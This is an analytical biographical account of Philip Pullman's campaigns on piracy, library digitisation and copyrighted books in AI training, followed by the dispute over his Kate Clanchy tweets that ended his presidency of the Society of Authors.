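In April 2019 the Society published a letter from 33 British writers, including Malorie Blackman and Neil Gaiman, urging the business secretary, Greg Clark, to act against websites that offer illegal downloads without paying authors or asking their permission. The writers were worried by research from the government's Intellectual Property Office, which found that about four million e-books read online in Britain in 2017, a sixth of the total, were pirated. World IP Review reported that Pullman called copyright "one of the bastions of civilized living" and described piracy as acid rain slowly dissolving it.

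The writers argued that if authors can no longer afford to write, readers will eventually have fewer new books. That is plausible, although four million pirated books represent fewer than four million lost sales, because some downloaders would never have paid. Pullman went further and called piracy "the very opposite of freedom of speech", because it stops people who create beauty or knowledge from earning even a modest living. This is less convincing, since piracy may make it impossible to live by writing but does not silence anyone as a censor does. The Intellectual Property Office agreed that the harm was unacceptable and said it was seeking voluntary solutions with online marketplaces and social media companies.

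Two years later, Pullman opposed a plan by the National Library of New Zealand to let the Internet Archive, an American non-profit digital library, digitise more than 600,000 of its books, whether or not they were in copyright. In *Sir Philip Pullman writes to the National Library*, Pullman (2021) objected that nobody had consulted the Society's members or "asked for their consent". He did not object to digitising old books that were out of copyright. For books still in copyright, he imagined someone telling a doctor that there would be no more pay, since the doctor would probably go on curing people anyway, and telling a farmer that the public would take the crops for nothing.

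The comparison with the farmer is inexact because the farmer no longer has the crops, while an author whose book has been scanned still has the book and loses only the sales that the free copy replaces. If the book has been out of print for decades, its author may lose no money at all but could still reasonably want a say in what happens to it. In that case, the right to refuse matters more than the payment. Pullman did not pursue this, and ended by asking the library to return to "the principle of paying fairly for the use of our work", as though payment would have settled the matter.

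### AI training

In July 2023, the year after he left the presidency, Pullman signed an open letter from the Authors Guild, the leading American organisation for professional writers, to the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI, IBM and Microsoft. The Mary Sue's *Authors Guild Issues Open Letter To AI Leaders* lists him among more than 15,000 signatories. They complained about AI training, in which a company adjusts a model using very large collections of text, including copyrighted books.

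They asked the companies to get permission before using copyrighted work in their AI programs, and to pay writers fairly for past and continuing use. They also wanted payment when AI output draws on their work, "whether or not the outputs are infringing under current law", as reprinted in Geek News Central's *The Authors Guild Posted An Open Letter To Generative AI Leaders* (2023).

Pullman had made the same demand for payment for use about library e-books. The demand for permission goes further, because the state pays for library loans without asking authors whether they agree to them. It is closer to his complaint to New Zealand, but in 2023 the signatories made permission a separate demand and put it first. Payment for labour is not at issue, because a company training a model wants books that authors have already finished.

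The demand about output is the newest. Pullman had previously asked for payment when somebody lent or copied a whole book. Here the signatories wanted payment for new text that might not contain any of their sentences, even where the law gave them no claim to it. Public Lending Right is a precedent of a kind, because Parliament created it to pay authors for library loans when copyright law did not. But libraries can count loans, while it is much harder to work out how much one novel has contributed to a chatbot's answer, and the signatories did not explain how anyone would do it.

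AI developers say they do not need a licence to train their models on books. In American courts, OpenAI and Meta have relied on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, and have argued that their models' output does not resemble the authors' books. On this view, a model learns general patterns of language from the text it processes, much as a young novelist learns from other novelists without owing them a fee. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted the fair use defence in cases that authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta, though one judge warned that such training would often be illegal.

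The Authors Guild (2023) rejects the comparison with reading as "inaccurate anthropomorphizing" and says that the companies copy the texts into the software. This is too simple, because a model mostly stores statistical patterns, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. The Guild has a stronger argument about how the companies got the books. A young novelist has to buy or borrow a book before learning from it, while the Guild says that most of the books in the training collections came from pirate sites. Pullman's 2019 objections apply to that copying, whatever a model later does with the text.

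Developers also argue that negotiating with every owner would be slow and expensive, because a model needs millions of works, each of which contributes very little. The Guild's answer is a collective licence, under which one organisation would agree fees with the companies and share out the money. The licence would cover future uses only if the author had opted in. For past uses, authors would be paid for something they had never agreed to, much as they are for library loans. The letter Pullman signed did not contain this plan, so signing it did not commit him to the plan.

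Unlike American law, British law has no general doctrine of fair use, and its copyright exception for computer analysis of text covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government began consulting on a wider exception, which would have let companies train commercial models on copyrighted work unless the owner had opted out. Writer Beware's *Turning Copyright on Its Head* (2025) describes the proposal as part of a larger plan to speed up AI development in Britain. Ministers feared that companies would otherwise build their models in countries with looser rules. But an opt-out treats authors who do nothing as having consented, the reverse of what Pullman and the other signatories had asked for. Two House of Commons committees held a session on the question, but Google and OpenAI declined to take part while the consultation was open, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

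Authors and musicians fought the plan as a data bill went through Parliament. In May 2025 the House of Lords voted by 272 to 125 for Beeban Kidron's amendment to give creators more protection, Fortune (2025) reported. The government prevailed, and the bill became law on 19 June without that protection. Mosse (2025), in *Kate Mosse’s diary*, called this an "ignominious end". Ministers still had to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026. A week before that date, campaigners at the London Book Fair were promoting a protest book that contained only the names of nearly 10,000 authors and empty pages, according to Vaz (2026), in *Don’t Steal This Book*.

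The March report did not settle British policy. Parliament has not enacted the exception, so a company that copies books in Britain to train a commercial model still needs permission, but British copyright law mostly does not apply to training done abroad. In October 2026 Anna Ganley, the Society's chief executive, complained of a "vacuum of any meaningful policy from governments" (Albanese, *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’*, 2026). The Society had just launched a charter for the ethical use of generative AI with other organisations. Its members objected, and it withdrew within about a week (The Bookseller, *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*, 2026).

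## How his presidency of the Society of Authors ended

In August 2021, while president of the Society of Authors, Pullman defended another writer's book on Twitter and insulted her critics. His comments caused trouble for the Society, which had not chosen to make them. An argument over whether he had been speaking for himself or for the Society led him to resign in March 2022, 15 months before his term was due to end.

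### A defence, an insult and an apology

The book was *Some Kids I Taught and What They Taught Me* (2019), Kate Clanchy's memoir of 30 years teaching English and poetry in British state schools. It won the Orwell Prize for political writing in 2020. In the summer of 2021, readers on the reviewing site Goodreads, and then on Twitter, criticised how Clanchy described some of her pupils, including Black and autistic children. They accused her of stereotyping pupils by race and disability, and of dwelling on skin colour and other physical features. Clanchy rejects the charge of racism. At first she also said that readers had made up the quotations they were sharing. The Independent's *Philip Pullman apologises after wading into racism row over Kate Clanchy’s memoir* pointed out that this was untrue. On 9 August she apologised and said she would rewrite parts of the book. Her publisher, Picador,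 also apologised.

Pullman, a former teacher, called Clanchy's book "humane, warm, decent, generous, and welcoming", and the Orwell judges had evidently thought well of it too. He then criticised people who disliked it, tweeting that anyone who condemned books unread would "find a comfortable home in Isis or the Taliban". He was replying to a tweet about the novelist Ayn Rand, which he had mistaken for one about Clanchy. He later deleted his reply.

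The mix-up does little to excuse him, since he thought he was describing Clanchy's critics. The description also did not fit the best known of them, the writers Monisha Rajesh, Chimene Suleyman and Sunny Singh, who had pointed to particular passages in the book. All three are women of colour and were receiving racist abuse online.

On 10 August Pullman apologised. He called some of the criticism of the book "reasonable and balanced" and said he had reacted in haste. He rejected the conditional wording "IF what I say has caused harm", saying he knew it had. The Bookseller printed the apology alongside the Society's response, sent the same day, in *SoA distances itself from president Pullman over Clanchy comments*.

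The next morning the magazine *Bad Form* published an open letter by Sabeena Akhtar in support of the three women. Its signatories condemned colleagues, almost certainly including Pullman, who had used their "power and influence" to talk over women of colour and had likened them to Isis or the Taliban. They wrote that the women were "already receiving threats" and objected that such a comparison put people already under threat in more danger. They did not accuse Pullman of starting the abuse.

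Reports of how many people signed range from 150 to more than 1,000, but they all describe the same letter. *The Philip Pullman affair shows social media is where good arguments go* (Thomas-Corr, 2022) gives the lower figure but quotes the same phrases, so 150 is presumably an early count. The Bookseller's *Book industry figures condemn abuse of Clanchy critics in open letter* put the total above 950, and it later passed 1,000. The signatories included Joanne Harris, who wrote *Chocolat* and chaired the Society's management committee.

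### Who spoke for the Society

According to The Bookseller (2024), the management committee sets policy, meets six times a year, and consists of twelve elected members and the chairs of groups such as the Translators Association. The chief executive, then Nicola Solomon, ran the organisation from day to day. Locus' *Pullman Steps Down as SoA President* quotes the Society's definition of the president as an ambassador who "comments on broad policy issues" and has no role in governing.

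This arrangement worked as long as everyone agreed. When they disagreed, the president had made no decision for the committee to overrule, and he had no vote on how it responded to him. The Society of Authors' (2014) articles of association included a clause on casting votes at committee meetings, but a casting vote could not help resolve a dispute with someone who was not on the committee.

In an email on 10 August to committee members and others answering authors' questions, Harris and Solomon encouraged anyone worried about another member's behaviour to complain under the Society's dignity and respect policy. A complaint might establish whether Pullman had behaved badly towards a colleague, but it could hardly settle whether a president may publicly hold an opinion that many members find offensive, or who should decide that.

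Harris and Solomon wrote that the presidency was honorary and that Pullman had commented "as an individual". They said that the Society, which had more than 11,500 members, did not tell members what to write or take part in disputes between them, though it would privately support any author targeted by abuse. They then asked authors to be "mindful of privilege" and of the effect of their words. Because this request came straight after the paragraph about Pullman, it was easy to read as a rebuke.

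People on both sides were dissatisfied. Singh had asked why she should trust the Society after what its president had said, and why only Harris there had defended her and her fellow critics or tried to restrain him. Suleyman told the BBC that "bridges have been broken in the publishing world". Carmen Callil, founder of the publishing house Virago, thought the Society had been too hard on Pullman and cancelled her membership. In her letter, which The Bookseller printed in full, she accepted that he and Clanchy had both made mistakes and that their words had hurt people. But she wanted the Society to support both sides publicly, condemn publishers who, she claimed, had made the two writers apologise "in the most humiliating ways", and press for a code of conduct in contracts that would protect all authors from abuse.

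### His case for resigning

On 20 January 2022 Clanchy and Pan Macmillan, which owns Picador, parted "by mutual consent", The Bookseller reported, and the company stopped distributing any of her books. Speaking "entirely for myself and not on behalf of any organisation", Pullman tweeted that he hoped she would find a publisher with more moral courage. In February he told the Society that he meant to resign as president, according to BBC News' *Sir Philip Pullman resigns as Society of Authors president after book row*, and the news became public in March. He stayed on the Society's council, a largely honorary body of eminent writers.

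Pullman argued in his resignation letter that the presidency is not an executive position, and that the members decide policy through the management committee. His statements about Clanchy were therefore his own, and he had never intended them as the Society's. He wrote that people had nevertheless treated them as the Society's, and that some, both inside and outside it, had pressed him to retract and apologise. He concluded that he would not be free to express his personal opinions while he was president.

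Much of this is hard to dispute. The Society itself had told people that he had no part in governing it and that he had written as an individual. People clearly confused his views with the Society's. Even Callil, writing in his defence, called him its chairman, a post he had given up years before. Solomon said she regretted that his personal views had come under so much scrutiny "because of his presidency".

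A president speaks for more than himself even if he has no executive power. Ambassadors don't make foreign policy either, but nobody treats their public remarks as private. The Society wanted Pullman as president because people listen to him, and he had used the title when it helped the cause. When he resigned as patron of the Oxford Literary Festival in 2016, he wrote that he "couldn't reconcile it with being president of the Society of Authors". The Society's 2022 tribute to him, reproduced by The Bookseller, credited his resignation with amplifying its campaign for festival fees. A president's words can also harm members. Any of Clanchy's critics who belonged to the Society were paying subscriptions to a union whose best-known representative had compared them to the Taliban. They could reasonably expect more of an answer from the Society than an email to committee members.

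But the Society could have answered them without asking Pullman for anything, by saying publicly that it rejected the comparison, that he did not speak for it on this subject, and that the abuse must stop. By his account, the committee went further and urged him to apologise. Once it had decided that he was writing as an individual, it had little right to examine his opinions beyond what its conduct policy allowed for any member. Harris, the chair, was also in an awkward position. She had influence over policy, and she signed a letter attacking him at about the time she was telling colleagues that the Society stayed out of such disputes. It is hard to see why Pullman, as president, could not tweet as a private person if she could sign the letter as one.

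Even so, "not free" is too strong. He was still president when he posted the January tweet about Clanchy's publisher, and a short disclaimer made clear that the opinion was his own. People might still object, but free speech does not protect anyone from objections. He could not speak without affecting the Society's reputation, but nobody in such a post can. His argument is a good reason for him to have left, but a weaker reason to think the Society had wronged him.

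Marina Warner, the novelist and critic, gave up her own membership "in an act of solidarity". She said that the Society was there to stand up for writers but had not been doing it, and spoke of a "climate of anxiety" among writers. Harris thanked Pullman warmly for his work and for his kindness to her during an illness.

### The leaked letter

Pullman's resignation letter had been courteous. On 1 September 2022 he wrote a much angrier one to the council's members, and somebody leaked it to the magazine *Private Eye*. He now said he had resigned because the Society had not supported him when people attacked him. He wrote that it had adopted "a position of self-righteous neutrality", "though more self-righteous than neutral". *The Bookseller* quoted his complaints that the committee had urged him to apologise "for something I hadn't done", and that he had received an "invitation" (his quotation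 marks) to race awareness training.

This is hard to reconcile with his public apology of August 2021, in which he said he knew he had caused harm. Perhaps he was thinking of another accusation, such as racism. Pullman also wrote that Solomon had told him in February of complaints, resignations and lapsed subscriptions since his comments, and that the Society might have lost 120 members as a result. That is about 1% of the membership, which still grew to more than 11,850 by March 2022. Not everyone who left had been offended by him, as Callil's case shows.

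He was just as critical of Harris. In August 2022, after an attacker stabbed the novelist Salman Rushdie, she had posted a jokey Twitter poll about death threats. She deleted it and admitted that she had misjudged the tone. A group of gender-critical feminists, who believe that biological sex should not give way to gender identity in law and policy, started an open letter calling for her to go, and her supporters wrote a rival one. Pullman thought her "facetious and flippant" comments showed how far the Society had declined. He suspected that a faction wanted to use the Society for "gesture politics", and called for an investigation "from outside".

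Pullman was now judging the Society by the tweets of one of its officers, Harris, though he had objected when other people judged it by his. He could reply that a chair, unlike a president, has power over policy, so her attitudes matter more. But Harris, like him, distinguished between her own views and her office. In *SOA AGM*, a post urging members to vote that autumn, she described her words as her own and "not an official SOA statement".

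Thomas-Corr, writing in the *New Statesman*, wondered why either of them tweeted at all. She thought Pullman's stand on free speech was valid, but whether a person should be allowed to say something is a separate question from who benefits when they do. The second question is fair to ask about the Isis tweet, which helped nobody, least of all Clanchy. It is less fair to his original praise of her book, because a writer under attack may be very glad of a famous colleague's support. Thomas-Corr also quoted a recent tweet of his, "Binary absolutism is deadly". Three years later, in *The Rose Field*, he gave the phrase to Malcolm in the lecture to Lyra that Claire Mabey disliked.

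### A vote and an empty post

According to *Private Eye*, the Society told members it would hold external reviews of how it handled complaints, communications and social media. This was part of what Pullman had asked for, although people reviewing procedures would not necessarily look for the faction he suspected. The Society had already investigated the claim that it failed to support gender-critical members, and found no basis for it.

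Ten members, including the writers Julie Bindel and Amanda Craig, then proposed resolutions calling for Harris to stand down and for a review of how the Society protected free speech, The Bookseller reported. Members voted on both at the annual general meeting on 17 November 2022, where the discussion was heated at times. Harris kept her post, and members rejected the review by 593 votes to 161, according to The Bookseller. Singh, in a tweet reproduced by The Canary, put the vote against each resolution at about 80%. Only around 6% of the Society's 12,000 members voted on the review, but Harris said that the meeting usually drew a hundred or so. She remained chair until her term ended in January 2024.

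When Pullman resigned, Solomon had announced that the Society was reviewing its constitution, including the roles of president, chair and committee. Members amended the articles at the same November meeting, according to the version filed by the Society of Authors (2022). They also voted to rename the council the Fellows, according to the Stationers' Company, and the presidential term fell from five years to three. The shorter term means an unhappy president has less time to serve, but it does not help people distinguish the president's personal opinions from the Society's official ones.

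No successor to Pullman appears to have taken office. In January 2024 the new chair, Vanessa Fox O'Loughlin, expected an honorary president later that year, and the incoming chief executive, Anna Ganley, told The Bookseller that she would work with the Fellows on the election. Members kept arguing about what the Society should say in public, and in 2024 they rejected a resolution on Gaza by 883 votes to 786, with 239 abstentions. Publishers Weekly reported that Singh was among the writers who left over the result.

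### Pan Macmillan's apology

In November 2025 Joanna Prior, Pan Macmillan's chief executive, said she was sorry for the hurt caused "to Kate Clanchy and many others". Prior had joined the company after it parted with Clanchy. She was responding to inquiries from the BBC, which was about to broadcast a six-part series on the affair that included interviews with Pullman and Rajesh.

On 4 August 2021 Picador drafted a press release praising Clanchy as "a force for good" in education and publishing, according to internal emails seen by the BBC and reported in BBC News' *Publisher apologises to author Kate Clanchy four years after book controversy*. Picador never issued it, and five days later apologised for the "emotional anguish" of readers instead. The draft lends some support to Pullman's jibe about moral courage, though Picador may have changed its mind because it had listened to the criticism.

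Mumford (2025), in *The publishing industry's shameful betrayal of Kate Clanchy*, welcomed Prior's statement as a belated apology for giving in to "right-on book-burners". Prior did not go that far. She did not say that the critics had misread the book, and her "many others" could easily include them, since some told the BBC that they too had been attacked and vilified. Clanchy read it that way too, and said she was grateful for the acknowledgement that she and many other people had been hurt. Her new publisher by then, Swift Press, had reissued the memoir in 2023.

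Clanchy has also criticised the Society for failing to support her. According to The Bookseller, it replied that she was not a member in 2021 and that it stays out of authors' quarrels. The point about membership is a reasonable answer to Clanchy, but the Society could not have given it to Pullman, who had been a member for 35 years when he resigned.
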